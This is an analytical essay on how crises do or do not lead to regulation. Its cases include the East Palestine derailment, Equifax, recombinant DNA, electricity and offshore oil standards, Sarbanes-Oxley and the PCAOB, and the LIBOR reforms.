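*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) suggests that a crisis is more likely to lead to significant rather than cosmetic change if officials have already put a lot of work into a reform that opponents blocked, if the harm is severe and has clear victims and villains, and if people feel the same thing could happen to them. A persuasive story about the cause and a series of similar crises also help. Even then, the process often takes a decade or more, partly because causes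 are hard to establish and policies are hard to write.

The list is plausible, and the blocked reform fits the Exxon Valdez well. But it would be easy to find a villain and a persuasive story behind any law that had already passed, so incidents that had some of these advantages and still produced no law are a better test.

### East Palestine and the Railway Safety Act

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, crews deliberately burned toxic chemicals from five tank cars, sending a huge dark cloud over the town.

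The accident exposed a voluntary arrangement that Congress could easily have made law. Railroads put heat sensors called hotbox detectors beside the track to catch failing bearings, but federal rules didn't require the detectors or specify when a train should stop. Three detectors had recorded the train's failing bearing getting hotter. Norfolk Southern's policy didn't require the crew to stop until it was too late, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026). As the bargaining models would predict, the industry made a stronger pledge before any law passed. In March 2023 the largest railroads promised to install about 1,000 more detectors and to stop trains at a common temperature threshold.

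The Railway Safety Act would make detectors mandatory and set rules for their use. A bipartisan version got through a Senate committee in 2023 but never passed the full Senate. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the committee's work on the bill, blames Republicans and railroad executives for its failure. The 2026 version has four Democratic and four Republican Senate sponsors.

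In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act to a large transport bill, which it sent to the full House (*Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*, 2026). In July the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach the act either to the long-term transport bill or to a temporary extension of the existing law. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees concerned, was leaning against using the extension.

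Congress then extended the existing transport law as part of a funding measure that runs to 11 December 2026, giving itself more time to negotiate the long-term bill, according to Jeans-Gail (2026), in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*. In early October there was still no rail safety law. Two senators had introduced a much smaller bill to raise federal rail inspectors' pay, which News and Sentinel's *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026) called "a starting point, at least".

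Industry opposition is one reason for the delay. NOTUS reported that freight railroads and their associations spent more than $33 million on lobbying in 2025. Some of that was probably for other issues, such as the proposed merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern.

The bill's crew requirement has also given opponents something to attack. Trains would need two crew members, according to *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety* (Spence, 2026). Unions want this, and most large railroads already do it under their labour contracts. But the train in East Palestine had three crew members, and investigators didn't fault them. Opponents can therefore support better detectors and still say that the bill uses the accident to settle an old labour dispute.

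A broader objection is about priorities. Train operations killed five people in 2023, while truck-related accidents killed 5,375, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). If new rules make rail freight more expensive, some of it may move to the roads. That is a reason to be careful about cost, but it is a weak objection to a cheap detector rule, and comparing deaths leaves out the risk of a toxic release in a town.

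### Equifax and the dispute over state law

In September 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax revealed that hackers had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers. The breach affected about 147 million Americans and exploited a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to patch. The company's chief executive left within three weeks, Congress held hearings, and members introduced several bills on data security.

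Congress did not pass a general data security law in the five years that followed. In October 2017, with the breach still in the news, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a rule that would have stopped many financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. But in May 2018 Congress gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free, as part of a law that mostly loosened banking rules.

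The main obstacle to a federal data security law was disagreement over preemption, or whether it should override state law. Business groups wanted a single national standard. State attorneys general and consumer advocates feared that it would replace stronger state rules with a weaker federal one. By the spring of 2018 every state had its own law on notifying people of a breach, so both camps found it easier to go without a federal statute than to accept the other's version.

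Punishing Equifax was also easier than passing a law in response to its data breach. In 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states, which weakened the argument that existing law could not deal with such breaches. The breach had many victims, but they were hard to picture because few people could trace a particular loss to it. Still, New York extended its cybersecurity rules to credit-reporting companies in 2018, and the Federal Trade Commission tightened its data security rule for financial companies in 2021. Equifax is a case without conversion only if those rules are excluded.

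### Recombinant DNA, where no accident came

Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, came close to federal regulation without any accident. Biologists worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 some called for a pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on precautions.

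The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it, but private companies were not bound by them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, partly to close that gap. Senator Edward Kennedy's version would have created a national commission to regulate the research.

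Scientists who had supported the precautions lobbied hard against the bills. They had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Preemption was a problem here too, because Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed its own ordinance and researchers wanted any federal law to override such local rules. Kennedy withdrew support for the bill that September, no other bill passed, and the NIH soon relaxed its guidelines.

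A warning from experts had been enough to raise the threat of legislation. The threat faded because the feared harm didn't happen and began to look less likely, while the funding guidelines gave Congress a working alternative to a law. An accident in 1977 might have changed the result, but only if it happened before Kennedy and the others lost interest.

### Whether any base rate can be defended

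The highest estimate, 60 percent, comes from Kahn's five disasters. A major federal statute followed three of them: the Superfund law on toxic waste after Love Canal, the right-to-know law after Bhopal, and the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez. Three Mile Island led mainly to tighter rules from the nuclear regulator, and Chernobyl had little effect on American regulation. The five weren't a random sample of disasters, and even if they had been, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

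Two studies of the chemical industry have longer lists of accidents, compiled without regard to whether a law followed. Barnett and King list 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, and adding Bhopal makes 93. The two main federal laws on chemical accidents in that period date from 1986 and 1990. If each resulted from a single accident, about 2 percent of the accidents led to a law. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001. Of the two laws, only the 1990 one passed in those years, and even if a single accident on their list led to it, the rate is about a third of 1 percent.

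These rates are rough because several accidents may contribute to one law and the lists come from a single industry. Still, the evidence suggests that an ordinary serious accident at an American chemical plant has at most about a 2 percent chance of leading to a new federal statute. The chance is probably much higher for a disaster that dominates the national news, but five cases are too few for a useful estimate. Adding East Palestine and Equifax would reduce the rate to three in seven, but choosing them because Congress failed to act would bias the rate downward, just as choosing cases because a law followed biases it upward.

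The count also depends on how long after an incident a law can pass and still be counted as a result of it. Superfund became law 28 months after the state declared an emergency at Love Canal, the right-to-know law 22 months after Bhopal, and the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The East Palestine derailment passed the 28-month mark in June 2025, and Congress had not enacted the Railway Safety Act. If it does, the timing will probably depend more on the transport law that Congress has to renew anyway than on lingering public anger about the derailment.

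## When the law adopts the industry's own standard

When an accident does lead to a binding rule, the industry has often already written a standard that could serve as the text. A government that adopts the standard saves a great deal of drafting, but its rule also omits whatever the industry chose to leave out. Voluntary standards became binding for American electricity companies after a blackout in 2003, and for offshore oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

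### How a private standard gets the force of law

The usual American method is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation cites an industry standard by title, edition and date instead of reproducing it, and requires companies to comply. For example, API Standard 53 covers blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that can seal an oil well if the crew loses control of it. A committee of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, wrote the standard, and API published the fifth edition in December 2018. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates drilling in American federal waters, proposed a regulation that cited this edition, invited comments and then issued a final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations,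 has to approve the citation and keep a copy of the standard on file. The fifth edition replaced the fourth as law on 10 August 2026, and BSEE can now penalise an operator that ignores it.

When a regulation cites an industry standard, only the cited edition is binding. The Federal Register office's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), exclude future revisions. Otherwise a private committee could change the law by revising its document, without public comment. The drawback is delay, which for API Standard 53 came to more than seven years. Companies that commented on the 2026 rule pointed to about 20 other standards that already had newer editions or replacements, but BSEE declined to add them because it had not included them in its proposal. According to BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), operators must follow the cited edition even if the publisher has since replaced or withdrawn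 it.

People may also have to pay to read what the law requires, because publishers own the copyright to the standards. API lets anyone read its safety standards online for free once a federal regulation cites them. To read some other publishers' standards, people have to buy a copy or make an appointment at a BSEE office in Texas or Virginia. Federal rules say that an incorporated standard must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. Petitioners asked for a definition of that phrase, but the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) only required agencies to explain what they had done to make each standard available. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post incorporated standards online for free.

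American law favours this method. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which took effect in 1996, requires federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" where they can. An agency may write its own standard if the private one is impractical or conflicts with other law, but it has to explain why to the White House budget office. The act doesn't govern when agencies regulate, but it gives the industry's text an advantage once an agency has decided to. The official case for the policy, set out in the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), is that it saves taxpayers money, encourages efficiency and promotes competition.

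Congress can also make a private standard mandatory, as it did with a toy safety standard in 2008. Or a law can require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, as some American states now do with AI developers' safety frameworks.

### Electricity: from a voluntary council to fines

The electricity industry's standards grew out of a blackout and a threat of legislation. On 9 November 1965 a protective relay at a power station in Ontario cut off a heavily loaded line, and within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States had lost power. In 1967 Congress considered a bill to give federal regulators authority over grid reliability. The bill didn't pass, and in 1968 the utilities set up the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation), which wrote voluntary standards for planning and running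 the grid.

Utilities had good reasons to cooperate while they were regional monopolies that could pass the cost on to their customers. But in the 1990s, federal policy opened wholesale electricity markets to competition. A company that held power in reserve, or gave up a profitable sale to protect the grid, was now helping its rivals. Two large blackouts in the western states in the summer of 1996 added to the worry about relying on voluntary standards, and by the end of the decade NERC itself wanted Congress to make its standards mandatory. The Senate passed a bill to do that in June 2000, but the House didn't act on it. The proposal then became a small part of much larger energy bills, which stalled over other issues.

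On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. A joint task force of the two governments reported in April 2004 that companies had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

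The law took almost two years to pass, even with a ready proposal, a famous disaster and the industry's support. Like the Railway Safety Act after East Palestine, the reliability provisions had to wait for a larger bill. One such bill failed in the Senate three months after the blackout, largely because of a dispute over whether to protect the makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits. Congress passed the provisions as part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

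The act adopted the industry's standard-setting process as well as its standards. It required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write reliability standards, which become enforceable once FERC approves them. FERC chose NERC. The commission can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to propose a change, but it can't write one itself. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition.

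Of the 107 standards NERC submitted, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83, which took effect that June, and left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. It also ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83, partly to carry out the blackout task force's recommendations. So only 27 of the 107, about a quarter, became law without FERC asking for changes or more information. FERC chose to enforce flawed standards while NERC improved them rather than wait for better ones.

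Most of the immediate rewriting concerned enforcement. A voluntary standard can describe good practice and leave the rest to engineers' judgment. But before the state can fine a company, the company needs to know who must comply, what evidence will show compliance, and how serious a given breach is. In November 2006 NERC sent FERC revised versions of 20 standards, which mainly added ways to measure compliance and levels of non-compliance and left the requirements unchanged. Other standards required regional organisations to set their own criteria, so there was no national requirement to enforce. FERC called these "fill-in-the-blank" standards, and they made up much of the pending group.

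The 2005 act allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation. NERC can impose penalties under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also act on its own. While companies were adjusting to their new duties, FERC told NERC to concentrate on the most serious violations until the end of 2007, according to Thomasnet's *FERC Approves NERC Standards to Improve Power Grid*.

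After the blackouts of the 1990s, many grid operators in the West had already tried something between a voluntary standard and a law by signing contracts that bound them to regional reliability criteria and to sanctions for breaking them. Companies that didn't sign had no such duty. FERC's *Order Approving Regional Reliability Standards for the Western Interconnection* (2007) extended eight of these criteria to every relevant company in the American part of the western grid.

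The western council described the new standards as exact translations of the old criteria, but companies immediately began to argue about what they meant. One standard required reserves in proportion to a company's "load responsibility". Industrial plants with their own generators objected that the term might include power they produced and used on site, which the grid had no duty to replace in an outage. Companies can often tolerate a vague phrase in a voluntary scheme, but once there are fines, it may determine who has to pay them. The sanctions also conflicted with NERC's national guidelines. FERC approved the standards but told the council to make specific changes when it wrote permanent versions.

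### Offshore oil: one standard over three decades

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Almost six months after the explosion, the federal government made an existing industry document, API Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), mandatory for every offshore operator in federal waters.

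RP 75 recommends that operators manage safety by, among other things, studying what could go wrong at each facility, reviewing changes to equipment before making them, training workers, investigating accidents and auditing the whole programme. API first issued it in 1993, according to Maritime Magazines' *New RP 75 Training Supports a Safer Offshore Future*. At the time, the offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service (MMS), was interested in requiring such programmes. The presidential commission on the spill later called the industry "an initial impediment" to the reforms MMS proposed in the early 1990s, as ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission* reports. API wanted the regulator to rely on self-regulation instead, and the regulator did so for most of the next two decades.

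In 1998, operators responsible for 98 percent of offshore production reported having a voluntary safety management programme, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). (MMS was renamed BOEMRE after the spill, and BSEE took over its safety work in 2011.) By 2006 the figure was about 60 percent. In 2009, 54 percent of operators had a programme, and some of those left out parts of RP 75. The 2009 figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it counts companies rather than production. The bargaining models would predict a decline like the one from 1998 to 2006 if operators came to think that the government was no longer likely to regulate.

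MMS asked for views on a mandatory programme in May 2006. In June 2009 it proposed to require four elements based on RP 75: hazards analysis, management of change, written operating procedures and mechanical integrity (inspecting and maintaining critical equipment). It based the proposal on 33 major accident investigations, 1,443 analyses of smaller incidents and 3,132 citations for breaking existing rules.

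Most comments opposed the proposed mandate. Companies wrote that their safety record was excellent, that a mandatory programme would prevent no more accidents than a voluntary one, and that the agency had underestimated the cost. Some objected that the agency had rewritten RP 75 in its own words and that operators already following the original would have to revise programmes that worked. They argued that any mandate should simply cite the standard. Five comments asked the agency to require every element of RP 75.

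The comment period closed in September 2009, seven months before the explosion. The final rule of October 2010 required operators to follow all 13 sections of RP 75. It also kept some of the agency's own requirements, such as those on record-keeping, contractor checks and safety analyses for individual jobs. BOEMRE's main argument against leaving the programme voluntary was that voluntary use had declined, and it refused to limit the mandate to operators with poor records. Operators had a year to comply. Those that did not could face citations, civil penalties or, in the worst cases, a ban on operating offshore.

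The 2010 rule let companies choose between an outside auditor and their own qualified staff. A second rule in 2013 required an accredited outside firm to lead the audits, and added four duties that weren't in RP 75. Companies must give workers the authority to stop a job that looks dangerous and to report unsafe conditions to the government, give employees a role in the safety programme, and make clear who has the final say over each facility's operations. Unclear authority had been a problem on the Deepwater Horizon, where the captain and the drilling crew's manager held command at different times.

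| | 2009 proposal | 2010 rule | After the 2013 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of RP 75 required | 4 | All 13 | All 13 |
| Main requirements from the regulator | Job-level safety analysis, contractor checks, records | Much the same, with changes | Also stop-work authority, final authority, employee participation, reporting of unsafe conditions |
| Auditor | Outside firm or company's own staff | Outside firm or company's own staff | Accredited outside firm leads |

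The government used an industry document for the new audits too. API had set up the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) after the spill, and the regulations cite the center's audit standards. But the center wrote those standards for its members working in deep water. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* therefore replaces "deepwater" with all water depths and "COS member company" with "you". It also takes precedence over any industry standard it conflicts with.

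The blowout had little to do with the text of the 2010 rule. BOEMRE acknowledged that investigators had not yet established the cause of the blowout. The agency also estimated that the most active operators would pay nothing to set up a programme because they all had one. BP was among the largest producers in the Gulf, so the new mandate probably changed more for smaller companies than for BP, whose well had blown out. BOEMRE estimated that a medium-sized operator with no programme would pay $365,000 to start one and $225,000 a year to maintain it.

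API published a fourth edition of RP 75 in 2019, but as of August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still cited the third edition, from 2004. In its 2025 agenda, BSEE planned to propose adopting the fourth edition and adding rules on cybersecurity.

### The case for industry-written law

Adoption can be slower than it appears. The offshore rule came less than six months after the explosion, but the agency had begun work on it with a notice in May 2006. Measured from then, the rule took about 4.4 years, the same as Public Citizen's average for major rules that began this way. BOEMRE could move quickly in 2010 because the standard already existed, the public had commented on a related proposal, and the 2006 notice had raised the option of requiring all of RP 75. The electricity standards took almost four years from blackout to enforcement, even though NERC had written most of the material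 beforehand.

The industry's expertise is a stronger argument. Few regulators employ enough engineers to write and update standards for every valve, riser and mooring rope on an oil platform. Companies see problems in daily operation that an agency may learn about only after an accident. They can also tell an agency when a rule makes no sense. In 2026 BSEE dropped two standards for measuring oil in horizontal cylindrical tanks after companies pointed out that none of the operators they had consulted used such tanks offshore.

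Companies are also more likely to accept rules that their own engineers helped to write. They know what the text means, may already follow it, and have less reason to challenge it in court. BSEE expected its 2026 update to cost the industry nothing extra because operators already used the standards. A rule that requires only what everyone already does won't prevent many accidents, but it can stop companies from abandoning the practice later, as they did with RP 75 when it was voluntary.

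### The lowest common denominator

The main objection is that companies won't vote for a standard they would find expensive to meet. Suppose an industry has ten companies, a new standard needs eight votes, and each company opposes anything stricter than its current practice. The strictest standard that can pass is the current practice of the third least careful company. If the government then makes it mandatory, only the two least careful companies have to improve. On these assumptions, adopting the industry's standard brings the least careful companies closer to the rest but does nothing about a danger that the whole industry has missed.

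The presidential commission made a similar criticism of API in January 2011. Industry officials had told it that API's standards increasingly failed to reflect best practice. One called them the "lowest common denominator", meaning that almost every operator could easily meet them. The commission thought that API's role as the industry's lobbyist had damaged its work on standards, according to Oil Change International's *API Is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*. Because the Interior Department relied on API's standards for its own rules, federal regulation had the same weaknesses. The commission saw the results in the decisions that led to the Macondo blowout. Before the explosion, for example, the crew misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed, and neither federal rules nor industry standards specified how to carry out or interpret the test.

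API replied that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident", and argued that companies had already taken significant steps to improve offshore safety (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). The first point has some merit, because one blowout can reveal a gap in API's standards but can't show that they are generally weak. The published criticism also relies heavily on what a few industry officials said, though they are more credible than outside opponents would be because they were criticising their own side. Improvements made after the spill don't resolve the complaint that one organisation both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation.

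A government can adopt an industry standard and then add to it. The offshore regulations require a programme that meets or exceeds RP 75, and in its 2013 rule BSEE made the programme stricter without waiting for API to revise RP 75. BSEE's staff also take part in standards committees, and the agency can ask for a new standard after an incident. A careful company may also vote for a strict standard over an easier one, because the strict standard will cost careless competitors more or because the company doesn't want to suffer for their accidents.

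Rules written by the government aren't necessarily better either, as the outdated drilling rules in force before the spill showed. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called for more effective government oversight but considered the industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture even more important.

FERC had tried to deal with the problem several years before the spill. Under its test for approving a NERC standard, agreement among the companies around a "lowest common denominator" is not enough, and the standard must protect the grid. If a standard falls short, FERC can order NERC to propose a better one, as it did for 56 standards in 2007. This lets FERC push for stricter rules without writing them, but it still depends on NERC to produce the text and needs staff who know enough about the grid to recognise a weak standard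 that the whole industry supports.

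## When the law replaces the industry's own arrangements

Lawmakers could use NERC's standards and RP 75 because the main complaint was that companies were free to ignore them. When a scandal discredits the industry's arrangement itself, lawmakers have to base the law on something else, often in a hurry. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress took up proposals reformers had pressed for years. When banks rigged LIBOR, an interest rate run by their own trade association, the British government commissioned a plan. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress based a certification law largely on what investigators had found.

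### The end of peer review in accounting

An auditor checks a company's published accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays for the audit. In the 1930s Congress considered giving the job to government employees but left it to private firms. Michael (2006), in *Self-Regulation for Safety and Security*, explains that by the 1990s nearly every firm that audited public companies belonged to a section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants whose members reviewed each other's work. A Public Oversight Board evaluated the reviews. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, describe that board as part-time, dominated by audit firms and having too little authority.

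The energy company Enron admitted accounting problems in October 2001 and was bankrupt by December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms. In January 2002 Andersen released a peer review by Deloitte, another of the five, that found Andersen's quality controls sound. On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, also an Andersen client, disclosed a $3.8 billion fraud. It had recorded ordinary running costs as long-term investments, an old trick for inflating current profits.

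By then the profession had little left to offer Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had proposed a new body to oversee auditors. The Public Oversight Board had lost much of its funding and then voted to dissolve itself. On 30 July President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

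The PCAOB registers and inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards and disciplines firms that break them. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and must approve its budget and rules. No more than two members may be accountants. Compulsory fees on public companies and brokers pay for it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the auditing profession's overseers more thoroughly than its rules. The act allowed the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to keep relying on the profession's standard-setters. The board declined, but in April 2003 it adopted the profession's existing standards as interim rules and promised to review them one by one. It didn't adopt a replacement for the quality-control standards until 2024.

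Private firms also went on doing the audits. A House amendment to create a federal audit bureau won only 39 votes. Congress had gone much further a few months earlier, putting federal employees in charge of airport screening after the September 11 attacks. Michael finds an older parallel in meatpacking. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy slaughterhouses, and demand for meat fell by half or more. Within about four months, compulsory federal inspection had replaced a largely voluntary system. The packers themselves wanted federal inspectors, because customers no longer trusted anyone else, and the main argument was about who should pay them.

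### Whether Congress enacted the wrong ideas

The WorldCom disclosure probably explains the speed and near unanimity of the final five weeks, but the text predated it. The House had passed its own bill in April. In the Senate, Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the banking committee, needed until the end of May to satisfy fellow Democrats and several more weeks to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant. In return for his support, Enzi secured the right of accountants to hold two seats on the new board. The committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4 a week before WorldCom's announcement.

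Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that Congress used the crisis to pass measures that had little to do with Enron's collapse and little evidence behind them. Romano concentrates on four provisions:

- Every member of a listed company's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor, must be independent of management.
- Auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
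- Companies may not lend money to their executives.
- The chief executive and the finance chief must certify the accounts.

Romano calls many of the provisions "recycled ideas", and the consulting ban is the clearest case. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, had campaigned for a total ban but settled for a much narrower rule in November 2000. After Enron, Levitt and Lynn Turner, the SEC's former chief accountant, advised the Democrats who were drafting legislation. The 2002 law prohibited two services that Levitt had failed to ban in 2000, designing financial computer systems and doing a client's internal audits.

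Romano then compares the provisions with the research. Of 25 studies on consulting by auditors, 15 found no connection with audit quality, one found none at the largest firms, and three found that audits improved. The other six found some harm, but the result of the leading one disappeared when other researchers refined its model. Ten of 16 studies of audit committees found no benefit from complete independence. Romano found only one study of executive loans, which suggested that they slightly increased executives' shareholdings in their own companies. The two studies of certification had conflicting results.

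Congress barely discussed some of these provisions. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill, eight mentioned independent audit committees and six mentioned loans. On the floor, the Senate replaced a loan disclosure requirement with the loan ban without debate. Romano attributes the poor deliberation to a falling stock market, an approaching election and a collapse in the political influence of groups that would normally have objected. Romano proposes making the four provisions optional and requiring Congress to review any emergency legislation periodically.

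The criticism of the loan ban is convincing. The consulting ban is harder to dismiss, because its purpose was to prevent rare disasters and most of the studies measured average effects. Romano cites a panel of experts that examined 37 audits by firms selling other services to the same client and found that none had suffered. But if consulting corrupted one audit in a hundred, a sample of 37 would include no corrupted audits about 69 percent of the time. Romano acknowledges that much of the research came out too late for Congress to use, though enough existed to justify more caution.

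The ban on auditors' consulting work was not necessarily a bad idea just because it was old. Congress had looked at separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the SEC had fought over it through two rounds of rulemaking, so the public debate was longer than for most emergency measures, even if little of it took place in July 2002. The charge that Congress paid too little attention is even weaker for the PCAOB, which Romano leaves out of the critique. Twenty-one senators and 24 House members spoke about the new regulator.

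Brown (2006) replies to such critics in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceding that the act had "uneven craftsmanship" and skipped some of the usual vetting. But Brown thinks the attacks were so fierce because many corporate law scholars believed that companies should largely set their own terms and that competition between states improved the law, and the act contradicted both beliefs.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the act after its first ten years. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence linking the improvement to the act was weak, and they couldn't conclude whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs. Researchers who had started out for or against the act had little reason to change their minds, and Romano's prediction that the provisions wouldn't help investors also remained unproven.

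Coates and Srinivasan dispute one of Romano's charges, that the act moved corporate governance from state to federal law. In their view, it did little of this outside audit committees and loans, and stock exchanges made most of the period's other governance changes through their own listing rules. But they call the changes to audit committees significant, so that exception is a large one.

The costs were easier to measure. They came mainly from section 404, which requires companies to report on their internal controls against fraud and error and requires an auditor to vouch for the report. Small companies paid disproportionately. The PCAOB relaxed its auditing standard for these reports in 2007, and most respondents to a later SEC survey said that the changes to section 404 had cut their costs by at least a quarter. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million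 from the auditor's check, and two years later it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. Much of this correction didn't need a new statute because the act had left the details to the PCAOB.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump administration, had called for merging its work into the SEC, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. Republicans on the Senate banking committee said the merger would save about $771 million over ten years. A House committee approved it on 30 April, and the full House passed it on 22 May as part of a tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025).

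Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they aren't really about the budget. A group of academics and former board members argued in the *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that the merger broke this rule, because the PCAOB gets no money from Congress and its fees are not public money under the 2002 act. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled against the provision. *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (Flook, 2025) reported that it would now need 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, and the Senate dropped the provision.

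Six days later, in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, Coates (2025) told a House subcommittee that there was "no serious debate" that the PCAOB had improved auditing. He cited a 2013 government survey in which 80 percent of companies thought the auditor's check had benefited their internal controls. Coates was considerably more confident in this testimony than in the 2014 review he co-wrote. Surveys of companies help show whether the burden is tolerable, but they can't show how much fraud the PCAOB prevented. Its inspections cover the auditors of all American public companies, so researchers lack a good comparison group, the same problem they have with INPO and nuclear plants.

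The PCAOB is still operating, with less money and lighter oversight in some areas. In November 2026 it approved a plan running to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from about $400 million in 2025. The same month it set up five new units in its enforcement division (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). But in August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Opponents who can't abolish a regulator may still be able to change its requirements. The PCAOB has proposed to rescind parts of its 2024 quality-control rules, including one that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

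### LIBOR and a plan written to order

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Lenders used it to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth at least $300 trillion. The banks' trade association, the British Bankers' Association, administered it. Each morning a panel of banks estimated their own borrowing costs, and LIBOR was the average of the middle half of those estimates.

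Dropping the highest and lowest submissions made the rate harder to manipulate, but one bank could still move it. Suppose 16 banks submit 3.01 percent, 3.02 percent and so on up to 3.16 percent. The middle eight average 3.085 percent. If the bank at 3.12 percent submits 3.00 percent instead, its submission is dropped, but the 3.04 percent submission moves into the middle eight and the average falls to 3.075 percent. That hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months to a trader with a $10 billion position.

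Traders at several banks asked colleagues to adjust their estimates for this kind of reason. During the 2008 financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier than they were. The press raised doubts about the rate that spring, and the trade association reviewed its arrangements but kept the basic system. On 27 June 2012, British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million in total.

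When the scandal broke, submitting an estimate was not a regulated activity under British law, and no criminal offence dealt specifically with rigging a benchmark. The British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the Financial Services Authority, then the country's financial regulator, to review the system. The Wheatley Review published a discussion paper in August and a ten-point plan on 28 September, about three months after the fines.

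Wheatley recommended keeping LIBOR but taking it away from the trade association. Banks would have to base their estimates on actual transactions as far as possible and keep records to justify them. The administrator would stop publishing rates for currencies and loan periods in which banks did little business, and would delay publishing each bank's estimate by three months so that banks had less reason to worry about how their estimates looked. Wheatley also wanted the law to regulate submitting estimates and administering the rate, make manipulation a crime, and let the regulator compel banks to take part.

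The government accepted the whole plan in October and added the LIBOR provisions to a bill already in Parliament, a reorganisation of financial regulation introduced in January. The bill became law as the Financial Services Act on 19 December 2012, less than six months after the Barclays fines, and the new regime began the following April. A subsidiary of the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange took over the rate from the bankers' association in early 2014.

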